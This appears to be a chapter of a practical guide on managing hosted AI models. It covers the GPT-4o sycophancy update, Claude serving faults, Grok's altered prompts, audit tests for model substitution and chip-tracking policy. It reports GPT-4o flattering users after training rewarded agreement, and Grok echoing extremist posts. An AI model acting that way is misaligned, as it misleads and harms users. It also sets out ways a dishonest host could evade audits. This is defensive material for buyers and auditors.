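OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its replies and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this score rewarded agreement. OpenAI had also made several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main score, which had been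 limiting flattery.

The company had tested the update in four ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert staff | Some said that the model felt slightly off |

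The experts did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good quantitative results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial was a particularly poor check for sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the replies, and flattery tends to make people like a reply.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which reduced the harm quickly, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

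The company promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the trial results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but customers cannot check whether a tester's doubts stop a release.

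A program that called the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` should have escaped the update, provided OpenAI kept that version fixed.

### Infrastructure faults: Claude in 2025 and 2026

Using a fixed model snapshot would not have protected users from the three faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025, because those faults were in the serving infrastructure.

| Fault | Models | Began | Fixed |
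|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September, and everywhere by 18 September |
| Improbable tokens made likely | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | By 2 September |
| Most probable token dropped | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The misrouting peaked at 16% of messages in one hour on 31 August, but a much larger share of users encountered it at some point. According to Anthropic, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. At the initial rate of 0.8%, a user who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted (1 − 0.992^45) if each message had been routed independently. In practice the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to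 go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore had a run of bad replies while others had none, and their reports contradicted each other.

A mismatch in numerical precision led to the dropped token. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits because the chip handles 32-bit operations faster. In a simplified example, one step calculates the highest probability as 0.3004 and sets that as the cutoff. Another step has rounded the same token's probability to 0.300, so the token falls below the cutoff and the program discards it.

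Anthropic's workaround from December 2024 dealt with this mismatch, but it also hid a separate compiler fault until Anthropic removed it in August 2025. The fault affected a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could make the fault appear or disappear. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact method that was slightly less efficient.

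Anthropic normally runs standard tests of ability and safety, has engineers try the model, and releases changes to a small "canary" group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a few bad tokens may not change a test score. The tests were also noisy, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routine load-balancing change.

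Customers had to wait for an explanation. On 9 September, five weeks after the misrouting began, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) gave dates for two of the faults, and the full report followed on 17 September. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the servers customers use. Such tests should catch misrouting, which a test on a correctly configured server cannot detect.

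The episode in spring 2026 involved Claude Code, the program around the model. Besides lowering the default effort and instructing the model to give shorter answers, Anthropic introduced a memory bug on 26 March. Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model has a record of why it made each change. To save money, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the program kept deleting it on every later turn of that session. The model continued working with less and less of this record, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

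The faulty code had passed reviews by people and software, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. It has since promised to have more staff use the public version, to test every change to the system prompt on each model, and to release changes gradually when they might reduce the quality of the model's work.

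Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and many suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, which it denied. The head of TrustedSec, a security company, said his firm had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's own tests, but it shows why customers should measure quality on their own work.

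### Altered instructions: Grok in May and July 2025

Changing a system prompt can alter a model's behaviour within minutes, without any training. In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that somebody had changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic, and had bypassed the usual review (VentureBeat, *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*). The company did not name the person or explain how they bypassed the review.

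In February, an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee for an earlier unapproved change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor replies around the clock.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, some of them unprompted. xAI said that an update to other code on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). xAI found the lines responsible by removing lines and testing the result. They told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok reflected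 the extremism in threads full of extremist posts.

A review of prompt changes could easily miss this kind of fault, because the July update changed the code that selects the instructions. Published prompts show readers what the company says it sends to the model, but without something like Apple's attestation, readers cannot confirm that the running service uses that text. An ordinary set of polite test questions might also have missed the fault, since the harm depended partly on the posts around the question.

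### Why an operator can roll back only its own part

Claude Code users could turn the reasoning effort back up themselves, but in most of these cases only the provider could restore the old behaviour. Cesarano and Monperrus describe this as a versioning gap. An operator should be able to record a working combination of components and return to it later. For ordinary software, a lockfile makes this possible by listing the exact version of every package. For an AI system, the list would also need to include the model, the prompt, the filters and any document index, because a change to one can break another.

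Suppose the insurer's software finds the payment in each draft by looking for a line that starts with "Amount". A new version of the model writes "Total" instead, so the software leaves the payment field blank. The insurer can restore its old prompt and software, but that doesn't help, because the change in the model caused the fault and the insurer cannot restore the old version.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's APIs offer fixed model versions, so Cesarano and Monperrus go too far when they write that customers have no version selector for a provider's model. But customers cannot choose the version of the infrastructure behind those models, or use a version the provider has retired. A lockfile can record which model the insurer tested, but the provider can still stop running that model.

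They also describe an observability gap, in which a faulty AI system usually keeps running and gives plausible answers. A missing package tends to cause an error message, but a worse model just produces worse text, and the dashboards still show fast replies and few errors. Even after somebody notices the problem, the cause is hard to find. In one of their examples, a company updates its document index, tightens a filter and edits its system prompt within two weeks. When answers get worse, nobody can tell which change caused it.

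One way to detect changes to a hosted model is to label every reply with the version of each component that produced it, and to watch for shifts in things such as reply length and refusals. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, mainstream serving software does neither. An operator can already label its own components, but only the provider can label its router, filters and compiler.

### A procedure for updates

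The insurer could manage a hosted model as follows:

1. **Fix the version.** Use a snapshot name, and confirm in the provider's terms that it is one. Set the reasoning effort and other options explicitly, so that a new default has no effect. Explicit settings may not last either, since Google deprecated three settings that control how the model draws tokens in July 2026.
2. **Build a regression set.** This is a collection of test requests that the insurer runs again after every change. It might contain 200 real requests, without personal details, and a list of what each letter must say. Some should call for an unwelcome answer, such as telling a customer that the policy excludes the claim, because a flattering model would soften it. Others should include abusive messages, to see whether the model copies their tone.
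3. **Compare the old and new versions.** OpenAI likewise advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost. The insurer should run each request several times, because replies vary, and read the failures as well as counting them.
4. **Try the new version on a small share of letters.** Employees should read every letter in the trial and be able to switch back at once.
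5. **Log every component.** For each letter, record the model requested, the model name that the provider returns, the prompt version, the settings, the versions of the insurer's own software and the time. The returned name could expose a redirect like Google's, if the provider reports the model that actually answered.
6. **Keep a tested fallback.** Run the regression set on it too.
7. **Plan for retirement.** Record each model's shutdown date and test its replacement well before then.

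The insurer should store the regression set itself. OpenAI offered a platform for building and running such tests, but in June 2026 it announced that the platform would close on 30 November and told customers to move to another tool.

The trial in step 4 has to be large enough to reveal rare faults. Suppose a fault spoils 0.8% of letters at random, and employees recognise every spoiled one. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the insurer needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.992 ≈ 373 letters. If it writes 1,000 letters a day and sends 5% of them to the new version, that takes about eight days. If the fault spoils 16% of letters, the insurer needs only 18, which takes less than half a day. A trial of 20 letters would therefore probably catch a fault that common, but would probably miss one like the early misrouting.

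Gradual rollout works only for changes that the insurer makes itself. A provider's infrastructure update may affect all the insurer's letters at once, without notice, so the insurer should also run the regression set on a schedule, perhaps daily. Small differences between runs are often due to chance, so the insurer needs a statistical test to tell whether the model has changed.

The right fallback depends on the fault. Switching to another host running the same model may avoid an infrastructure fault. In August 2025, for example, misrouting was far rarer through Amazon and Google than on Anthropic's own service. Switching hosts would not help if the model's weights were bad. In that case, the insurer needs a model from another company or an older version, which will eventually become unavailable. During a short interruption, employees can write the letters.

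OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but it may give only two weeks for previews. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten these periods. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, which is three months' notice. Fine-tuned versions shut down with the model they are based on. OpenAI provides shutdown dates in a machine-readable form, so the insurer can check them automatically. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep a model longer.

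### Pinning and missed safety fixes

A fixed version protects the insurer from bad updates but may also keep it from getting good ones. If OpenAI had offered the flattering version of GPT-4o as a snapshot, a customer who had pinned it would have stayed on that version after OpenAI restored the earlier one for everyone else.

Whether a customer who has pinned a model version receives a fix depends on where the provider makes it. Customers with pinned versions of Claude received the September 2025 repairs automatically because those repairs were in the infrastructure. A provider can also tighten a filter for every version at once. But if researchers find a phrase that makes a model reveal confidential data, and only further training removes the weakness, the provider will release the retrained model under a new name, and customers pinned to the old version will not get the fix.

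Pinning is still the better default for a business, because a model it hasn't tested can go wrong in ways that the provider's own tests miss. Switching gradually is also easier than with firmware, because the old and new models usually remain available together for some time. The insurer can move a few letters at a time to the new model and go back to the old one without reinstalling anything.

The insurer should limit how long it stays on an old version, for example by testing each new one within a month of its release. If a provider announces a serious weakness that affects the insurer's use, the insurer should run the regression set that day and switch unless the new version fails on something important. Until it switches, it can reduce the danger by having employees check more letters or turning the feature off. A system that can pay claims without human approval needs a shorter limit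 than one that only drafts letters, since an attacker could use the same weakness to take money.

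## Testing whether a hosted model has changed

A regression set can show the insurer that its letters have got worse, but the insurer needs other tests to check whether the service has changed since last week and whether it is running the model it names. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats both questions as the same statistical problem. The customer collects two sets of replies to the same prompts and tests whether they could have come from the same source. To check for a change since last week, the customer compares the service's current replies with last week's. To check that the service is running the model it names, the customer compares the service's replies with those from a trusted copy of that model.

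One reply cannot show whether a hosted model has changed. The wrong model may give a good reply, and an unchanged model can answer the same prompt in different ways, because the serving program picks each token at random according to probabilities the model computes. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. The probabilities also vary slightly, depending on which accelerator handles the request and what else it is processing. Honest hosts of the same model choose different temperatures and system prompts, often without telling customers, so an odd reply may not be a sign that the model has changed.

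### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. It reported that the model's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

Those figures come from a revised version of the paper. Chen and colleagues first reported a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in that test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would get full marks on such a test, even if it cannot do the arithmetic. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". The critics concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence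 that it had lost ability.

The revised test had 500 primes and 500 composites. The June version labeled 98.7% of the numbers composite, so it scored about 50%. The March version did much better than guessing. The critics used different composites, which may explain why their findings seem to contradict this result. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, and about three-quarters of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 3. The critics left out every number with a factor below 30. The June version had also stopped showing its work, although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, accuracy fell only from 60% in March to 51% in June.

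OpenAI offered the two versions under different names, so the dispute, now past, never concerned a secret change. It still shows test writers that a test whose right answer is always "yes" measures a model's habit of answering "yes" instead of its skill. The critics also accepted that a change of behaviour can break a customer's software as badly as a loss of ability.

### Hosts that serve a different model

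In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models. Replies from 11 of them differed statistically from replies generated with the weights Meta had released. Compression or a badly implemented setting could explain this, though some services differed from the original by more than an entirely different model would.

The evidence against unofficial resellers is stronger. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 services from three resellers that offer well-known models in countries where the developers do not. A fingerprinting program sent each service a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 services failed. The "GPT-5" sold by two resellers looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a controlled trial, the program wrongly flagged genuine services 3% of the time,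 so false alarms would explain about one of the 11 failures.

All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test, but they answered about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had limited the model's reasoning to save money. Higher prices did not predict better accuracy.

Gateways, which offer many developers' models through one account, also vary. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. When they requested GPT-5, their classifier recognised 97% of the replies as GPT-5 both from OpenAI's own service and from the best gateway, but only 13% from the worst gateway.

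These studies cover resellers and other third-party hosts, and do not show that developers secretly replace models on their own services. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguishes complete replacement from dilution, in which a dishonest host sends only some requests to another model. Dilution saves less money but is much harder to detect.

### Ranking replies against a trusted copy

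The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needs only text from the service. The auditor must also run a trusted copy of the model. The test has four steps:

1. Send an ordinary prompt to the service once and to the trusted copy 100 times.
2. Score every reply by how surprising its tokens are to the trusted copy. The score is based on each token's place in the copy's list of likely next tokens.
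3. Find where the service's reply ranks among the other 100, as a fraction from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat this for 100 prompts.

If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the 100 fractions should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

Here n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest fraction. With four prompts, the evenly spread fractions 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give the lowest possible value, about 0.02. If the service's replies are unusually surprising, with fractions of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the value is 0.61. The test raises an alarm when an unchanged model would produce such a high value less than 5% of the time.

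Zhu and colleagues tried the test on a small Llama model at two commercial hosts, Nebius and Novita. It raised an alarm in 96% and 99% of trials, compared with 9% when they ran the model themselves on a different accelerator. The test was worse at detecting compression. The researchers varied the share of replies that came from a compressed model from 0% to 100%, and averaged the test's power (its chance of raising an alarm when it should) across that range. The average was 39% to 64% for three models stored in 4 bits per weight, and 5% to 13% for 8 bits, which is hardly better than the false-alarm rate.

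A host would struggle to recognise this audit, because it uses ordinary prompts and sends each one only once. But a host that knew the method could try to evade it by using the cheaper model only for prompts on which that model's replies would get typical scores, a tactic Zhu and colleagues did not test.

### Tracking token probabilities

An auditor who only wants to know whether a service has changed does not need a copy of the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. The service must return log probabilities for the most likely tokens, and 23% of the services the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter did so.

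The auditor sends the letter "x", asks for one token back and records the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. The auditor does this ten times now and ten times later, then averages each candidate's log probability within each batch. The test statistic is the absolute difference between a candidate's two averages, averaged across all candidates. For example, if there are two candidates and one moves from −0.50 to −0.62 while the other moves from −1.20 to −1.05, the statistic is (0.12 + 0.15)/2 = 0.135.

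A permutation test then shows whether chance could explain the difference. A program shuffles the 20 records into two random groups of ten, recalculates the statistic and repeats this many times. If only 1% of the shuffles give 0.135 or more, the service has probably changed.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange, with 58 altered versions of each of five small models. Their method gave a changed model a higher statistic than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for the test by Gao and colleagues. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but was poor at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute and alters a model much less. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year.

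The researchers then tracked 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They asked four companies about some of the earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method flagged changes cheaply, but most of them remain unconfirmed.

This audit is easy to evade. A host can recognise a one-letter prompt and send it to the old model, stop reporting probabilities, or refuse requests for very short replies. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, but not for requests sent directly to OpenAI.

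*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that works without access to probabilities. It searches for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing. The researchers found such prompts for about three-quarters of 131 services. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. Together AI had announced one of these changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion.

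### Counting the most surprising replies

An honest host's higher temperature makes all its replies somewhat more surprising, while dilution adds a few very surprising ones. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use this difference to detect dilution without flagging every host that has unusual settings. The auditor needs text from the service and a local copy of the model's weights:

1. Send 200 ordinary prompts, once each.
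2. Use the local copy to calculate how surprising each reply is. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. The reply's score is z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation.
3. Find the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to roughly zero. This removes most of any shift that affects all the replies.
4. Count the replies that still score above 3, and raise an alarm if there are too many.

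Real replies score above 3 more often than the roughly one in 740 that a normal distribution would give, so Mei and colleagues set the limit by running the genuine model locally with 16 to 19 honest combinations of settings. The limit was five to eight replies out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

An audit took two to eight minutes on one accelerator and less than $0.16 in service charges. On 26 honest services that ran Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%, and it was below 0.5% for 22 of them. When the researchers had a cheaper model write 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, each a combination of genuine model, substitute and reply length.

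Neither the rank-based test nor the one by Gao and colleagues detected 10% substitution at all when replies were short. API-TAIL's own developers made that comparison and adjusted the older tests to tolerate the same range of honest settings, which makes them less sensitive.

A host could evade API-TAIL by substituting a model closely related to the named one. When the substitute was the previous release of Qwen, served from its developer's own platform, the test detected it in at most 7% of audits with long replies, even with a quarter of the replies replaced. A host could also evade the test by replacing fewer replies. With 5% replaced, the test detected the same substitute in only 11% of audits with short replies.

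| | Rank-based uniformity test | Probability tracking | API-TAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this the named model? | Has the service changed? | Is this the named model? |
| Needed from the service | Text | Token probabilities | Text |
| Compared with | Replies from a local copy | The service's earlier probabilities | A local copy's probabilities |
| Requests | 100 | 10 at each of two times | 200 |
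| Easiest evasion | Replacing a small share of replies | Treating one-letter prompts differently | Using a close relative of the model |

A host could evade all three tests by giving the genuine model only to accounts it suspects of auditing. The insurer should therefore audit from the account it uses to draft its letters and, where the method allows, with prompts that resemble its real requests.

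### False alarms from daily audits

If the insurer ran API-TAIL every day on the honest service with the highest false-alarm rate, it would get a false alarm about every two weeks (1/0.069 ≈ 14.5 days). Staff would probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously. At a rate of 0.5%, the insurer would get a false alarm about every 200 days.

The insurer could run a second audit after each alarm and act only if the second also raises an alarm. If the audits are independent, the chance of two false alarms is 0.069 × 0.069 ≈ 0.0048, or about 1 in 210. The power also falls, from 69% to 0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 48%. If a substitution lasts, the lower power mostly delays detection. With a 48% chance of confirming the substitution each day, the insurer would have about a 1% chance of missing it for a whole week.

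Repeated audits of one service may not be independent, however, because the cause of a false alarm can persist. One service that Mei and colleagues tested adds its own system prompt to every request. API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, so a second audit would usually repeat the false alarm. A substitute that closely resembles the genuine model could also escape detection repeatedly. Reusing the same 200 prompts, or reaching the same faulty server each time, makes the results more alike too.

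The insurer should use new prompts for each audit and send them at different times of day. It should also record how often each service triggers an alarm in the first few weeks. A service that triggers one in 80% of audits from the start probably has an unusual setting or the wrong model, and the insurer should ask the host which. If the rate later jumps from 1% to 50%, something has probably changed.

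### What to do after an alarm

The insurer should first save the replies, with their times and settings, and repeat the audit with new prompts. It should then look for a trivial cause. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, a test that compares text character by character flagged one host's Mistral model in every trial. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each reply. When the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

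The insurer should also run its regression set straight away. If the letters fail, it should switch to its fallback before looking for the cause. If they pass, it can keep using the service while it reads the changelog and asks the host whether the weights, precision, system prompt or hardware changed around that date.

Some hosts do answer when asked about a change. ZDNet Korea's *AI에도 지문 있다…몰래 바뀐 모델 잡아내는 기술 등장* describes a monitoring system that detected a change at the host Parasail in December 2025. Parasail confirmed that it had replaced hardware after a server failed. The insurer can also compare hosts. In the same system's November 2025 results, Moonshot's own Kimi K2 service was completely stable, while DeepInfra's service for the same model seemed to change almost every time.

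If the host gives a convincing explanation and the letters are still good, the insurer can record new replies as its baseline. If the host refuses to explain, the insurer should consider moving to another host but be careful about alleging fraud. Zhang and colleagues stress that even a fingerprint match with a cheaper model does not show what the operator intended.

### Why closed models are harder to test

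The insurer can get a reference copy of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, provided it checks the download as it would any other model. Running the copy may be expensive. API-TAIL's low cost applies to models of about 30 billion parameters running on one accelerator, and Kimi K3 needs several accelerators. The insurer could rent a machine for the audit or share the expense with other customers.

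Customers of a closed model have no reference copy, but those who buy access through a reseller can compare the reseller's service with the developer's own. *KBF* (2026) does this using stored answers from the developer's service. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and flagged none of the 16 controls in which the model had not been substituted.

That comparison cannot test the developer, because the developer's own service is the reference. If a developer had sold a cheaper model under the name of a more expensive one from the start, later audits would show only that nothing had changed. Customers can still check for later changes by tracking probabilities or responses to near-tied prompts. The near-tie method fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, because the auditor cannot see the first token.

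Better evidence, such as attestation or a mathematical proof, requires the provider's cooperation. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that can prove that a particular model produced a particular reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the weights, and then creates a proof for each reply. The customer can check the proof in about 17 seconds without seeing the weights.

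FlashProve needs roughly 72 to 94 times as much accelerator time as ordinary serving. The prototype also uses a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. None of 192 replies from ordinary serving matched that version's top choice at every token, so a provider would have to change how it runs the model as well as pay for the proofs. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic has not announced plans to add FlashProve to its commercial Claude services.

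## Judging suppliers that keep power over a product after sale

Tests of a hosted model can reveal only what a supplier has already changed, so a buyer also has to decide how far to trust a supplier that might track, disable or alter its product later. In 2025, for example, China's internet regulator accused NVIDIA of selling chips that could be tracked and switched off remotely. In 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, partly because the company can change its models.

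Accusations like these often mix up four questions that need different evidence:

| Question | Where to look for an answer |
|---|---|
| Capability: could the supplier do it? | Technical tests, documentation and the routes by which updates arrive |
| Intent: would the supplier want to? | Contracts, public statements and past conduct |
| Legal compulsion: could a government make the supplier do it? | The laws of the countries where the supplier operates |
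| Evidence of use: has the supplier done it? | Logs, incident reports and court records |

Answering one question does not answer the others. A server maker whose firmware updates install automatically could stop the insurer's server even if it does not want to, and a well-meaning supplier may have to obey a government order.

### China's accusation against NVIDIA

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025 over the H20, an accelerator designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The US government had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reports that the regulator demanded that NVIDIA explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks". The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its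 chips, and pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking in exported chips.

NVIDIA replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips have no backdoors, which would let someone access or control them remotely, and no kill switches, which would let someone disable them remotely. It argued against ever adding kill switches, mainly because attackers could find and use them too. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 project of the US National Security Agency that encrypted messages but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found flaws in it that would have allowed tampering. NVIDIA accepts monitoring software that customers choose to install, but not a control built into the chip that they cannot remove.

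Neither side has publicly proved its case. The regulator relied on unnamed experts, and no published examination of an H20 has found a remote shutdown function. NVIDIA has offered only its own assurance, which a buyer can hardly check because inspecting a chip in enough detail requires its layout and destroys the chip.

NVIDIA's denial also leaves out driver and firmware updates. The company could use an update to stop accelerators from running in certain countries, at least on machines that install it. A buyer who asks NVIDIA about kill switches should therefore ask about updates too.

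### How a chip can prove where it is

A location check based on a "ping" measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Suppose an auditor wants to confirm that an accelerator is in Singapore. As in attestation, a server in Singapore sends the accelerator a random number to sign and return. The server also times the round trip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so

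greatest possible distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

If the answer takes 5 milliseconds, the accelerator is at most 500 km away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slower answer, such as one that takes 40 milliseconds, is a reason to investigate, because the accelerator could be in Shenzhen or on a slow network in Singapore. A fast answer is good evidence that the accelerator is nearby, because a smuggler can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows.

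The signature prevents a different machine in Singapore from responding in place of the missing accelerator. But a smuggler who extracted the chip's key, as researchers did with an Intel attestation key in 2025, could put the key in a decoy.

A location check only produces information, and the accelerator keeps working whatever the result. Remote shutdown requires a circuit or program that stops the chip when it receives a command or fails to receive permission. Showing that NVIDIA can locate a chip is therefore not evidence that it can turn one off.

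### The Chip Security Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can verify whether someone has illegally diverted them. The department could choose software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits of the buyer's site. It would then have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. Another rule would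 require reports to the department when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when somebody has tampered with it.

The quoted provisions call for verification and do not require remote shutdown. The later study is more open-ended, so a foreign buyer cannot assume that the requirements will remain limited to verification.

Rehman objects to periodic audits because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can rearrange the chips first. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that US prosecutors, in a case about servers diverted to China, allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors. A replica without a genuine chip could not produce the signed answer that a ping check requires.

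Congress had not passed the Act by 4 December 2026, but it was close to doing so. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Bloomberg's Eastland reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final bill, and that negotiators had changed it very little. Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

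The chip industry opposed the Act. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster recalls NVIDIA's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. Foster sponsors the bill and wants people to think it workable, but NVIDIA's own products support the claim that a chip can report its country. His account is not enough to establish whether a check would work against an owner determined to cheat, which is harder to judge.

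Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced accelerator, and the chip could connect only after the licence was verified. This is much closer to a kill switch. Depending on the design, the licence issuer could stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence, and a fault in the licensing service could stop honest customers' chips too.

### From optional software to a condition of sale

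NVIDIA announced its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. The customer installs an open-source program on each server, and the program sends readings such as temperature, power use and faults to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA can estimate a chip's location from these readings and from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, though it does not automatically receive every customer's location. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot disable a chip or change how it works.

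Jacobs doubted that the software would do much against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it. Less than a year later, in early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that new cloud partners in Southeast Asia had to enrol. On 30 November NVIDIA said it would require some neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to show US auditors which chips they have and where they are. NVIDIA will also visit customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

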